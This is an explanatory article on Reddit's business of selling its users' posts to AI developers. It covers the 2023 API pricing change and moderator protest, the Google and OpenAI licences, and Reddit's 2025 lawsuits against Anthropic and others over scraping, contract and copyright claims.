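# Reddit's data licensing strategy and its lawsuit against Anthropic

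## What Reddit has to sell, and who owns it

Reddit is an American online discussion platform, founded in 2005 and based in San Francisco. People post questions, stories, links and opinions under pseudonyms, and others reply in comments. Discussions take place in hundreds of thousands of communities, called subreddits, each with its own subject and moderators. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026.

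Reddit sells advertising beside these conversations and sells AI developers bulk access to the text under paid contracts called data licences. Google and OpenAI are the best-known buyers. Reddit has also sued companies that it says take the text without paying. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in a California state court. In October 2025 it sued four more companies in a federal court in New York, including Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, and SerpApi, which sells data copied from Google's search results. But Reddit's users wrote nearly all of the disputed text and still own it, which accounts for much of what is unusual about the contracts and lawsuits.

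### Why AI developers want the text

A chatbot uses a language model, a program that learns to produce language from an enormous quantity of existing text. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) in the New York case, the site holds billions of posts and comments from nearly two decades. Every post is dated and new ones arrive all the time, so a developer can find opinions on a phone released last week as well as past arguments about the previous model. The text is also sorted by subject into subreddits, such as one on tax law or on one make of motorcycle, where people who know the subject, or at least care about it, correct one another in public.

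Reddit's readers also vote posts and comments up or down, and an AI developer can use the votes as ready-made judgements of quality. Reddit's *Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion to Remand* (2025), from the Anthropic case, quotes *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper that Anthropic researchers published in December 2021. The researchers were training a preference model, which predicts which of two replies a person would prefer and needs a great many pairs of replies with the better one marked. They took pairs of Reddit comment threads and marked as "better" the one whose last comment had more upvotes, which gave them 1.1 million pairs for training and 11,000 for testing. They reported that a model trained first on public data of this kind learned more efficiently afterwards from a small set of comparisons. They also singled out more than fifty subreddits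 for the quality of their data, including r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind.

That paper is better evidence of the text's value than Reddit's own claims. Reddit's complaint quotes an AI executive calling its data "like manna from heaven", but Reddit chose that quotation as a plaintiff with a price to justify. Anthropic's researchers had no reason to overstate the value of Reddit's text in 2021. However, votes measure popularity, and a joke can get more of them than a correct answer. In CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska recalls that Google's AI search summaries once produced a pizza recipe with glue in it, which she traces to the prominence of Reddit's joke posts in AI data.

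### Training and retrieval

Training is one of two ways AI companies use the text. A developer runs posts and a great deal of other text through a model, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts language better. The posts influence the model, but it contains no separate record of each one that an engineer could look up and remove. Reddit's lawyers quote Claude as unable to tell whether its training data included posts that users had deleted. A chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, but it is difficult to tell from a trained model whether a particular post was used.

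Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. The system searches for relevant pages, takes passages from them and composes an answer, usually with links. Perplexity mainly works this way. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), describes it as a search engine combined with a language model, and notes that the models it had released by then were modified versions of other companies' open models. Such a company may have little use for Reddit's archive as training material but still need new posts.

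The difference between training and retrieval affects the price. A developer who wants training data can pay a fixed sum for an archive. Retrieval goes on every day, and outsiders can count how often an AI system cites a site. CJR reports that the analytics firm Profound counted citations from August 2024 to June 2025 and found that Google's AI summaries and Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other domain, while ChatGPT cited only one domain more often. Reddit's executives have since suggested a price that would rise as the site becomes more important to AI answers, which suits retrieval much better than training. Retrieval can also reduce visits to Reddit, because a reader who gets the gist from an AI answer may never open the thread or see the advertising next to it.

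Reddit's lawsuits differ in roughly the same way. Reddit accuses Anthropic mainly of training Claude on Reddit users' posts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), it accuses Perplexity of feeding snippets of Reddit posts into a database that Perplexity's service uses to answer questions.

### One post, two ways out

A company that wants a million Reddit posts like one man's account, in a subreddit for people with a chronic illness, of how he came off a medicine can ask Reddit for them or take them without asking.

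A company that asks Reddit for access uses the Data API, Reddit's official interface for other companies' software. The software needs Reddit's authorisation, must identify itself, and can make only a limited number of requests. Reddit also limits how the company uses and stores the data. The standard terms allow the company to use the data in its own app. Reddit says in its complaint that they forbid AI training and any commercial use without a separate agreement. An AI developer that asks for access therefore signs a data licence and receives users' posts with Reddit's consent and on its conditions.

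A year later he changes his mind and deletes the post. A second interface, the Compliance API, then automatically notifies Reddit's licensees, whose contracts require them to delete their copies. A retrieval system that complies will stop quoting him. But removing the post from a developer's training files does not change a model that has already learned from it, so only the next model will be trained without it.

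A company that takes Reddit posts without permission will scrape them, which means copying a website's content in bulk with automated programs. Its crawler, a program that visits pages by itself, requests a post much as a browser would and saves what comes back. Search engines also use crawlers, and website owners have long used a file named robots.txt to tell them which pages they may visit. Reddit's file disallows the whole site to any crawler that Reddit has not approved, but the file is only a request, and a crawler's operator can ignore it. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* reports that in December 2025, Judge Stein of the federal court in New York ruled that crawling a site against its robots.txt file does not violate the federal law on bypassing technical locks.

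Reddit tries to block scrapers by limiting how many requests one internet address can make, setting puzzles that supposedly only people can solve, and watching for odd patterns of traffic. Scrapers respond by spreading their requests over many addresses and disguising their programs as ordinary browsers. They can also collect Reddit posts without visiting Reddit. Google has permission to show the posts in its search results, so a scraper that gets past Google's own defences can run thousands of searches and copy the snippets. Reddit alleges that SerpApi and two other defendants did this.

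When a user deletes a post, the scraper gets no notice and its copy remains. Reddit also pays to deliver the pages that are scraped. The networks that carry them charge by volume, so Reddit argues in the Anthropic case that every unauthorised request to its site adds to its bill.

### Who owns the post

Under Reddit's User Agreement, users keep ownership of their posts and give Reddit a licence to use them. Reddit cites the September 24, 2024 version of the agreement in its New York complaint. The licence is non-exclusive, so a user could publish the same words in a book or license them to an AI company. Posts are also the kind of work that copyright protects. The federal judge in the Anthropic case treated them as original expression, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026).

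Reddit's non-exclusive licence to users' posts is enough to run a licensing business. Techdirt dislikes the Google deal but concedes that it more or less fits within the permission users gave. The buyer gets dependable access, fresh posts and notices of deletion, but it can't keep the posts from anyone else, because Reddit never had that power.

The same licence is little help in a copyright suit, because under the Copyright Act only the owner of a copyright, or someone with an exclusive licence, can sue for infringement. Reddit accepts this reading in its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), an April brief in the New York case. The right to sue over posts therefore belongs to the users, who are millions of pseudonymous writers. Hardly any of them will have registered a copyright in a comment, as US law generally requires of American authors before they sue.

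Reddit does own some of what is on the site. In the same brief, it claims copyright in "tens of thousands" of posts, comments and other works that it wrote itself, which is less than one in ten thousand of the billions on the site. It also claims copyright in its compilation and arrangement of what users wrote. Copyright in a compilation covers the selection and ordering of the material, so a company that copies the posts but not the arrangement does not infringe it.

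Reddit has therefore turned to legal claims that do not depend on owning the posts, the simplest of which is breach of contract. The User Agreement forbids scraping without written consent and commercial exploitation of Reddit's content, and these terms bind any company that has agreed to them, whoever wrote the posts. Reddit argues that Anthropic agreed each time its crawlers visited the site. That is open to dispute, since a crawler that never logs in never clicks a button to accept the terms. The blog post Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reddit v. Anthropic Complaint (PDF)* points to an earlier case, Meta v. Bright Data, in which a court held that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not bar logged-off scraping of public data. That decision depended on the wording of Meta's terms and does not settle what Reddit's terms mean, but a defendant will cite it.

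Reddit also has claims under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Trespass to chattels is interference with someone's movable property, here the servers that crawlers load with requests. Tortious interference is wrongful disruption of a contract between other people. Reddit says it has promised its users control over what they post, and that it cannot keep this promise when a scraper holds copies that the Compliance API cannot reach. The complaint against Anthropic also includes claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, but no copyright claim.

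Against SerpApi and Perplexity, Reddit relies mainly on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Reddit argues that it can sue without owning the copyrights itself, because the Act gives a claim to "any person injured" by a violation. SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, replied in a blog post quoted by The Salem News that no court had ever allowed such a claim from a party that neither owned the copyrights, nor held an exclusive licence, nor controlled the lock. Techdirt had made a similar objection the week Reddit sued, saying that a licence from users gave Reddit no right to sue over their copyrights. On July 31, 2026, the judge agreed with Reddit that the Act's wording lets parties other than copyright owners sue. Loeb & Loeb report that most of the section 1201 claims went forward, though Reddit still has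 to prove them.

### Fair use and broken promises

Fair use is a defence in US copyright law that permits some copying of a protected work without the owner's consent. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and what the copying does to the market for the original.

When Reddit sued Anthropic, courts had not settled how far fair use covers AI training. *Beyond Copyright* (Cohen and Lawn, 2025) interprets Reddit's choice of claims as a way around that uncertainty. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but a contract claim alleges a broken promise, and people can promise not to do things that copyright law allows. For example, a reader who signs an archive's rule against photographing manuscripts breaks it by taking a picture, even if the manuscript is four hundred years old and its text is out of copyright.

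Reddit's lawyers use a bookshop analogy to argue that whether Anthropic may steal books is a separate question from whether it may train on books it obtained lawfully. The analogy slightly favors Reddit, because scraping, unlike theft, leaves Reddit with its posts. Reddit also has to show that Anthropic did something wrong besides copying, because federal law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are really copyright claims under another name.

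## From free access to paid licences, 2023 to 2024

The licensing business that Reddit wants the courts to protect is recent. For most of the site's history, anyone with basic programming skills could collect posts in bulk through the Data API for free. App makers, academics and moderators built tools on the API, and companies used Reddit's posts to train language models.

### Charging by the call

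In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would start charging for its API according to use. Steve Huffman, its co-founder and chief executive, gave AI as the reason, claiming that conversations on Reddit were extremely valuable to the models behind chatbots like ChatGPT (Gordon, 2023, *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data*). According to Platformer's *Reddit goes dark*, the stated purpose was to fend off language models such as those of Google and OpenAI, which had been trained on Reddit's public posts. Both companies had licences for Reddit's data by May 2024.

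Reddit also presented the change as a duty to its users, citing an obligation to be "stewards of this content" in a statement that Social Media Today quotes. Social Media Today's own explanation is that AI tools looked likely to make a lot of money and Reddit wanted its share. Twitter had recently changed its API prices for much the same reason.

Under the new terms, Search Engine Journal reported that week, developers needed Reddit's prior approval to train language models on its content, and Reddit would count such training as commercial use. Paying for API calls therefore did not give a company the right to train on the data it retrieved.

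Reddit set the price at 24 cents per thousand calls. An app makes a call whenever it fetches a page of posts, opens a thread or records a vote. Christian Selig, the developer of Apollo, calculated that his app made about seven billion calls a month and would owe Reddit around $20 million a year. Platformer describes Apollo as the most popular app of its kind on the iPhone, with about 50,000 paying subscribers. Selig's estimate works out to roughly $400 a year for each subscriber.

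At the same price per call, an AI developer would have paid very little. An app fetches the same popular threads repeatedly for different people, while a developer building a training set needs each post only once. Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), which described its business to future shareholders, puts the archive at more than one billion posts and 16 billion comments at the end of 2023. Even at one call for every item, the whole archive would have cost about $4 million, a fifth of Apollo's annual bill. The fees fell mostly on apps, and if anything in the new policy kept AI developers out, it was the clause on training.

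Reddit had another reason to want the apps to shut down, or at least pay. In the same filing, it says one threat to its advertising revenue is people reading Reddit through other companies' apps that don't carry its ads. Huffman's explanation may still be true, but it explains the training clause much better than it explains the price.

### The June 2023 protest

In the week of June 12, 2023, volunteer moderators closed thousands of subreddits to normal use. Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest that is among its biggest* (2023), an Associated Press story, connects the protest with worries about moderation and accessibility as well as the fees. Some independent apps had features for blind users that people did not want to lose. Moderators also used outside software to deal with spam and abuse, and Reddit later conceded in its filing that losing such tools could make it harder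 for moderators to enforce their rules.

Reddit kept the fees, and Apollo shut down at the end of June, as did the popular Android apps Sync and Reddit is Fun. In the filing, Reddit wrote that moderators had disrupted their communities, often in violation of its rules, but that this had not materially affected the business. Its user figures support that, with 21% more daily logged-in visitors in the last quarter of 2023 than a year earlier. However, the figures don't show who left, and Reddit acknowledged that a small number of users write a large portion of the content, so it could have lost many of its best contributors even as its visitor count rose.

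Researchers lost access too. The change affected Pushshift, which copied Reddit posts and stored them for researchers and moderators. In an August 2024 letter, Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, accepted that Reddit had aimed the change at large AI companies and had since promised to keep access free for researchers. But she wrote that the change had still limited their access and had affected many tools, projects and archives. She saw promise in Reddit's new partnership with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study data without exposing it, but remained concerned about how much independent researchers could see before that autumn's US election. Researchers now mostly need Reddit's permission to study it at scale, which is awkward because Reddit is also the subject of their research.

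### The January 2024 contracts

Reddit had said in 2023 that AI developers would have to pay, and the filings for its initial public offering showed how much some had agreed to pay. It sent a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on February 5, 2024, and made its filing public on February 22. Reddit reported that in January it had signed data licensing agreements worth $203.0 million in total, with terms of two to three years. It expected to record at least $66.4 million of that as revenue in 2024 and the rest later. Fortune (2024) reported the same figures from the filings when the share sale took place in March.

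Reddit's revenue in 2023 was $804.0 million, about 98% of it from advertising. The 2024 minimum equalled about 8% of that revenue, but a larger share of the company's 2023 net loss of $90.8 million. Delivering text that users had already written costs little, so most of the licence money could go towards reducing that loss. Robison (2024) linked the deal to Reddit's "profit prayers" in the headline of *Reddit’s reported $60 million data deal with Google may be the answer*.

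Reddit was much more cautious in the filing's section on risks. Companies have a legal incentive to be pessimistic there, but some of the warnings were specific. Reddit said that it had only a small number of partners and that one of them accounted for a substantial portion of its licensing revenue. Partners might not renew, or might renew for fewer services at lower prices. Reddit might also fail to meet its own obligations, including performance requirements for the API. Some companies might refuse to buy the data, "given its open nature", because they could copy the posts from the web. Reddit wrote that some had already built very large commercial language models this way, and that it planned to enforce its terms against them vigorously, which could take years. Sixteen months later, it sued Anthropic for copying posts in breach of those terms.

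Reddit did not name the smaller buyers in these passages, but it described the customers it wanted, including investors who trade on shifts in public mood and manufacturers looking for opinions on a new product. It offered these customers paid API access above a certain volume of requests, and it listed model training as a separate use. Its 2023 statement had already mentioned "social listening tools", software that tracks what people say about a brand. Selling data for these uses is an older business than chatbots and probably a steadier one, but in early 2024 it must have been worth little compared with the contract with the one large partner.

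### Google and OpenAI

Press reports soon identified that partner as Google. On February 16, 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Is Said to Sign AI Content Licensing Deal Ahead of IPO* (2024) described a contract with an unnamed large AI company, worth about $60 million on an annualised basis. It cited people familiar with what Reddit had told prospective investors. The following Wednesday, Reuters named Google as the company and gave the same sum, according to 404 Media. Google announced the partnership the next day without mentioning a price.

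Reddit disclosed the $203.0 million and $66.4 million figures itself, while the $60 million figure comes from a press report citing unnamed sources. If the Google licence was one of the January contracts, as the timing suggests, it made up about 90% of the $66.4 million minimum for 2024 and left some $6 million for everyone else. This is an inference, and an annualised price need not match the revenue that Reddit recorded in a calendar year, but the estimate fits the warning about reliance on one partner.

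Google said in *An expanded partnership with Reddit* that it now had access to the Data API, which would help it "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit content. The licence covers training, and the right to display should also cover retrieving posts for AI answers. Reddit planned to use Vertex AI, a Google cloud service, to improve its own search.

Google said in its statement that the partnership did not change its use of "publicly available, crawlable content for indexing, training, or display". It had been crawling Reddit for years to build its search index, and it evidently considered itself free to train on those pages with or without a licence. On that view, the $60 million paid for fresher posts in a more convenient form, along with what Google called "enhanced signals" for interpreting them. Google may also have been paying to avoid a lawsuit from Reddit. The contract is weaker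 evidence of what training permission is worth, because a buyer that thinks it already has the right to train has less reason to pay a high price for permission.

The OpenAI partnership followed on May 16, 2024. In a joint statement (OpenAI, 2024), the companies said OpenAI would use the Data API to bring Reddit content, especially on recent topics, to ChatGPT and new products. OpenAI would also become an advertising partner, and Reddit would build features for users and moderators on OpenAI's models. The statement is vague about training, but Fortune (2024) reported that the deal let OpenAI train on Reddit's data and display its content.

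Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a conflict of interest because he owned shares in Reddit. OpenAI disclosed his shareholding at the foot of the announcement and added that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. According to Fortune, Reddit's shares were up 13.7% the next morning, which raised the value of his stake.

Neither OpenAI nor Reddit disclosed a price, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Reddit announce deal to bring ‘timely and relevant information’*. The price can't be worked out from the January total, because Reddit had reported that total months earlier. A leaked figure might also mislead, since the companies were trading advertising and software as well as data, and outsiders can't tell how much each offset the price of the others.

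### What a licensee receives and owes

Licensees receive new posts as people write them. The data comes in labelled fields, so their software doesn't have to extract the text from web pages. The deals otherwise vary. Huffman told Axios (*Reddit CEO*, 2024) that commercial users should pay through "bespoke" arrangements, which he likened to merger negotiations.

On May 9, 2024, a week before the OpenAI announcement, Reddit published its first Public Content Policy, which sets out what content the company will license and what buyers may not do with it. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company needed such guidelines partly because of a perception about what licensees could do with the data (Bloomberg News, *Reddit Lays Out Content Policy While Seeking More Licensing Deals*, 2024).

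Reddit promised never to license private messages or mail between moderators and users. It also promised not to reveal email addresses or browsing histories. According to ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy*, the policy also denies partners access to adult media and forbids them to use posts for background checks, facial recognition or government surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) adds that the policy bars licensees from making the content available to law enforcement agencies and bans sending advertisements to users without their consent.

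These are sensible limits for a site where people discuss their illnesses and marriages under pseudonyms. Users are not parties to the contracts, so the limits protect them only if Reddit enforces them. Reddit told investors it might not be able to adequately control its partners' misbehaviour.

The most demanding rule, which is the reason for the Compliance API's notices, requires partners to respect a user's decision to delete a post. They must also respect Reddit's removal of posts that break its content rules.

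Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* quoted the rule when it was new and asked whether anyone could remove a deleted post from a model already trained on it. In practice nobody can, so deleting a post may keep it out of future training but won't erase what existing models have learned from it.

The duty also depends on Reddit's goodwill. Under the User Agreement as revised in August 2024, users grant Reddit a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence, with no exception for posts they later delete. The promise about deleted posts comes from Reddit's policy and its contracts with buyers. Reddit could relax both without asking its users, although privacy laws might stop it in some countries.

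### Closing the site to other crawlers

It is hard to sell a licence for text that other companies can take for free. In mid-2024 Reddit announced that it would update its robots.txt file to help enforce the new policy, and would continue to slow or block crawlers it did not recognise. Researchers and organisations such as the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, would keep access for non-commercial purposes. Anyone else who wanted large-scale access to Reddit content would have to apply, and Reddit wrote that it was selective about whom it trusted.

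The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported that from about June 25, Reddit used its robots.txt file to instruct every crawler to stay out of the entire site. A search engine that obeys this instruction can't fetch new threads, so its Reddit results go stale. By July 24, Willison was calling Google the only search engine that still worked on Reddit. One of Google's own testing tools appeared to receive a different version of the file.

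Willison thought Google's licence probably explained the exception, but noted that nobody had confirmed this. Another possible explanation is that Reddit needed the visitors Google sent, with or without a licence. Reddit had told investors that it relied on search engines such as Google for visitors, and that changes to search algorithms had helped to increase its audience in late 2023. Reddit loses few visitors by blocking a small search engine, and a copy of Reddit made for a search index can also supply an AI system with answers. Whatever the motive, the result favored the largest search company, and people who preferred another search engine could no longer find new Reddit threads there because of a dispute that was mainly about AI.

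The robots.txt file also matters in contract law, because Reddit's User Agreement permits crawling "in accordance with the parameters" in that file. Once the public file disallowed everything, an unapproved crawler could no longer rely on that permission. The change therefore strengthened Reddit's position against any company that a court considers bound by the agreement.

### The people who write the posts

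In 2023 Huffman had objected to AI companies building valuable products out of Reddit's conversations without paying. Reddit's users can make much the same complaint about Reddit. They write the posts, and by Reddit's own account in the California report, volunteer moderators do most of the moderation in their communities without its involvement. "We did not create these communities. Reddit's users did," Huffman wrote in the letter that opens the share filing. 404 Media concluded from that filing that users had been right to see many of the previous year's changes as attempts to exert control over the site and make money from their data.

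On pay, Reddit's answer is that users agreed to a royalty-free licence when they posted. The User Agreement also describes moderating as an "unofficial, voluntary position". Reddit could point to some benefits, but none of them is payment for the licensed text. It set aside shares in its public offering for eligible users and moderators, who could buy them with their own money at the offering price. It also reserved about 1% of its common stock for community programmes. Its Contributor Program lets some users earn money when others reward their posts, whether or not an AI company uses those posts.

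If Reddit had divided the $66.4 million minimum equally among the 73.1 million people who visited on an average day in late 2023, each would have received about 91 cents for the year. Equal shares would make little sense, since most visitors write little or nothing. Paying by contribution could give prolific writers and hard-working moderators a noticeable amount. It could also make the content worse, because people would have a reason to post when they had little to say, or to let a chatbot write for them. That risk is a fair argument against paying by the post, but a weaker one against paying moderators or funding the tools they asked for in 2023.

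Consent is the more difficult point for Reddit. Users grant it a broadly worded licence that lets it pass their posts on to partner companies. The August 2024 version of the user agreement says that this licence includes the right to use posts "to train AI and machine learning models". Reddit told California that it had recently added an example from its Public Content Policy to that clause, and the policy dates from May 2024. Reddit therefore spelled out AI training in the agreement only after it had signed the January contracts. The older wording may well have been legally sufficient, but someone who posted about a divorce in 2012 could not reasonably have been expected to foresee that the post might be used to train a language model.

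Reddit consulted a group of moderators when it wrote the Public Content Policy. It had already sold the first licences, so the moderators could influence the conditions of sale but not the decision to sell. The User Agreement leaves communities little room to bargain for themselves. Moderators may not make an agreement with an outside company on behalf of their subreddit without Reddit's written approval, or take payment from outsiders for moderating. Users can license their own posts elsewhere, but a subreddit on tax law, for example, can't offer its archive to an AI developer and share the proceeds. Its members can still delete their posts or stop writing, and its moderators can protest again.

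The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened a non-public inquiry into how Reddit sold or otherwise passed on its users' posts to companies that train AI models. It notified Reddit in a letter that the company received on March 14, 2024, days before it first sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *FTC launches inquiry into Reddit's AI deals, ahead of IPO* (2024). The agency's staff wanted a meeting and planned to request documents. In a public disclosure quoted by The Record, Reddit said that the interest did not surprise it, given how new such arrangements were, and that it did not believe it had engaged in any unfair or deceptive practice.

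A former FTC official told Axios that other companies were receiving similar letters, which suggests that the agency was trying to understand a new market rather than singling Reddit out. Such a letter does not mean that a formal investigation will follow. No finding for or against the licences appears to have become public.

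## The complaint against Anthropic, June 2025

By the spring of 2025, Google and OpenAI had each held a Reddit licence for about a year or longer, but Anthropic had none. On June 4, Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court. Stempel reports in *Reddit sues AI startup Anthropic for allegedly using data without permission* that the two companies' offices are about a ten-minute walk apart.

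Reddit alleges that Anthropic copied its users' posts without permission to train Claude, and continued to copy them after announcing that it had stopped. According to PPC Land, Reddit's 28-page complaint dismissed Anthropic's talk of trust and ethics as "empty marketing gimmicks". The insult has some legal purpose, because Reddit also alleges that Anthropic misled the public. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025), filed that August, summarizes the allegations and cites the complaint's paragraphs.

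### The 2021 research paper

Reddit's oldest evidence is a paper by Anthropic staff, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which describes training preference models on pairs of Reddit comment threads ranked by upvotes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of the paper's 22 authors, though Reddit counts more than thirty. Reddit infers from the paper that Anthropic was training what would become Claude on Reddit posts as early as December 2021.

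The paper supports part of that. Anthropic's researchers clearly had a large quantity of Reddit text, trained models on it, and picked out the subreddits they thought best. But they were testing a method, and they used this Reddit data in the second of three training stages. A language model first learned from general text. It then learned to rank replies using millions of ready-made comparisons from Reddit, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and Wikipedia edits. Finally, it learned from a much smaller set of comparisons made for a particular task, such as judging summaries. Askell and colleagues list the sources of the general text as filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, along with books and several smaller collections. They don't name Reddit in that list, although Common Crawl may well include some of its pages.

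Reddit also writes that Anthropic counted Reddit data among the "good" samples for fine-tuning language models. In the paper, "good" only means the higher-ranked member of a pair, whichever website it came from. The researchers did fine-tune one language model to imitate the higher-voted Reddit comments, but they did this to produce inferior examples for comparison. They paired each original comment with its imitation and marked the imitation as worse.

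The source of the posts could matter more to the lawsuit than their use. The researchers downloaded them from Pushshift, the outside archive that Reddit cut off in 2023, so they did not need to crawl Reddit. Reddit's contract claim depends on showing that Anthropic agreed to its terms by visiting the site. A company that got the text from someone else can argue that it never agreed to those terms. The researchers also removed deleted comments from the data, but they could not remove comments that people deleted later.

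Anthropic did not start selling Claude until March 2023, and Askell and colleagues do not say what happened to their research models. It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic kept using Reddit posts after finding them so useful, but Reddit would need Anthropic's internal records to prove which posts were used to train which version of Claude.

### The block list and the access logs

In July 2024 Steve Huffman complained in an interview with The Verge that Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity treated everything on the internet as free to use. Quartz quotes him as saying it was "a real pain in the ass to block these companies". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Reddit had been "on our block list for web crawling since mid-May" and that the company had added no Reddit addresses to its crawler since then.

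Reddit treats this reply as an admission of earlier wrongdoing. The reply does suggest that Anthropic's crawler had been free to visit Reddit before mid-May 2024, and probably that it had done so. It is less clear whether those visits broke any rule. According to Willison, Reddit's robots.txt file did not block all crawlers from the whole site until about June 25. PPC Land reports that before May the file contained the remark "Our robots.txt file is for search engines". A person would understand from this that AI developers were not invited, but crawlers generally follow the file's coded instructions and skip the remarks. Since the User Agreement permits crawling that follows the file, Anthropic can at least argue that its earlier visits were allowed.

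Anthropic would have a much harder time defending visits after July 2024. By then Reddit's robots.txt file disallowed all crawling, and Anthropic had said publicly that Reddit was on its block list. "That statement was false," Reddit writes in the complaint, as quoted in MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*. Reddit says its audit logs show that Anthropic's bots accessed its content more than 100,000 times in the following months. If the logs are right, this is the clearest evidence of misconduct in the complaint.

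The logs don't establish whether the requests succeeded. Reddit says the bots accessed its content, but Stempel reports that they "accessed or tried to access" it, and Claims Journal mentions only attempts. A request that Reddit blocked would have returned no posts. The logs also don't establish who sent the requests. A crawler gives its name with each request, and anyone can use the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot. PPC Land notes that ClaudeBot had no system for verifying its identity, so Reddit would have to tie the requests to Anthropic another way, such as by their internet addresses. Nor can the logs show that Anthropic trained Claude on any of the text, because a server log doesn't record what the sender did with it.

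A total of 100,000 requests is also small for Reddit. Apollo, the app that closed in 2023, made about seven billion calls a month, or 100,000 in under 40 seconds. One page can contain hundreds of comments, so 100,000 successful requests could have yielded a lot of text, but only a small fraction of Reddit's more than 16 billion comments.

Reddit's best evidence that Anthropic used its data dates from 2021, while its best evidence of rule-breaking is from late 2024. Cohen and Lawn say the alleged scraping ran from December 2021 to October 2024. Anthropic trained the first public versions of Claude between those dates, and Reddit most needs documents for those years.

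### Claude's answers about its training

Reddit also asked Claude whether it had been trained on Reddit data. Stempel quotes Claude's reply that it was "trained on at least some Reddit data", and according to PPC Land, Claude named particular subreddits, including r/explainlikeimfive and r/WritingPrompts.

These answers are embarrassing for Anthropic but weak as evidence. A chatbot normally has no access to a list of the files it was trained on. It produces a plausible answer from patterns in its training text, which probably includes many articles about how companies train chatbots. Both subreddits appear in the 2021 paper. If Anthropic's training data included that paper, or news stories about it, Claude could have named the subreddits without being trained on any posts from them, so the answers and the paper may not be independent evidence.

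Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who writes about scraping, asked ChatGPT the same question and describes the result in *Reddit Challenges Anthropic’s Scraping to Create Generative AI Models* (McCarthy, 2025). ChatGPT replied that it had been trained on Reddit data and gave three examples. One was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers had trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges, but DialoGPT's training is not evidence about ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's answer and Claude's are both probably right, though a court would want better evidence than a chatbot's answer. It would be surprising if training data drawn from a large part of the public web included no Reddit posts.

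Reddit puts more weight on Claude's statement that it could not tell whether its training data came from deleted posts. Reddit warns that something a user wrote "during a moment of vulnerability" and later deleted may survive in Anthropic's servers and models. That may be true, but Claude's uncertainty doesn't show that Anthropic's servers or models contain any such post.

### Warnings and failed licence talks

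Reddit alleges that it told Anthropic directly that scraping violated the User Agreement and was otherwise unlawful, and that Anthropic continued. *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the bots kept coming despite requests to stop. The date of the warning matters because from then on Anthropic could hardly deny knowing about Reddit's terms.

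Reddit also says that Anthropic refused to sign the kind of licence that Google and OpenAI had signed. But Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by Claims Journal, that the companies had held several conversations about a licence and that he had been optimistic until recently. They may only have disagreed about the price or the conditions. Reddit had blurred the difference between refusing to negotiate and failing to agree before. In July 2024 The Verge paraphrased Huffman as saying that Microsoft and others were refusing to negotiate, and a Reddit spokesperson then explained that Microsoft had negotiated but the two sides had not agreed, according to Engadget's *Reddit CEO wants Microsoft to pay for its content*.

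### The five claims

All five claims arise under California law. Anthropic's first defence was that federal copyright law displaces most of them. Even if that defence fails, Reddit must still prove the elements of each claim.

To prove breach of contract, Reddit has to show that a contract existed, that it kept its own side, that Anthropic broke the contract, and that the breach caused a loss. It relies on its User Agreement, which says that people accept the terms by using the site. Reddit argues that Anthropic accepted the terms whenever ClaudeBot, Amodei or his co-authors on the 2021 paper visited or logged on, and broke them by scraping posts and exploiting those posts commercially. It claims lost licence fees, higher server costs and a reduced ability to protect users' privacy.

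Lawyers call an agreement like this, which nobody has to click to accept, a browsewrap. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, had to search Reddit's home page for the link and found it at the bottom of a side column. He thought a win for Reddit on this basis would "completely blow up online contract formation law as we currently know it". McCarthy agreed that the claim should fail, because he saw no evidence in the complaint that Anthropic knew or should have known of the terms. Courts elsewhere have sometimes held sophisticated companies to such terms without that proof, particularly companies with similar terms of their own, but he wrote that no court had applied this reasoning in California.

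The objection is strongest for the early years. It is much weaker if Reddit can prove that it warned Anthropic and that the visits continued. Goldman also suggested that Anthropic's employees might have learned of the terms when they opened Reddit accounts, though he did not think Reddit was making that argument yet.

A plaintiff claiming **unjust enrichment** seeks the return of a benefit that the defendant gained at the plaintiff's expense and cannot fairly keep. California courts disagree about whether this is a separate claim. Reddit pleads it as an alternative, so it matters mainly if the contract claim fails. Reddit says Anthropic knew it could buy a licence but took the same posts for free, which gave it an advantage over competitors that pay. Goldman pointed out that OpenAI has an interest in the result because it would like its rivals to bear the same cost.

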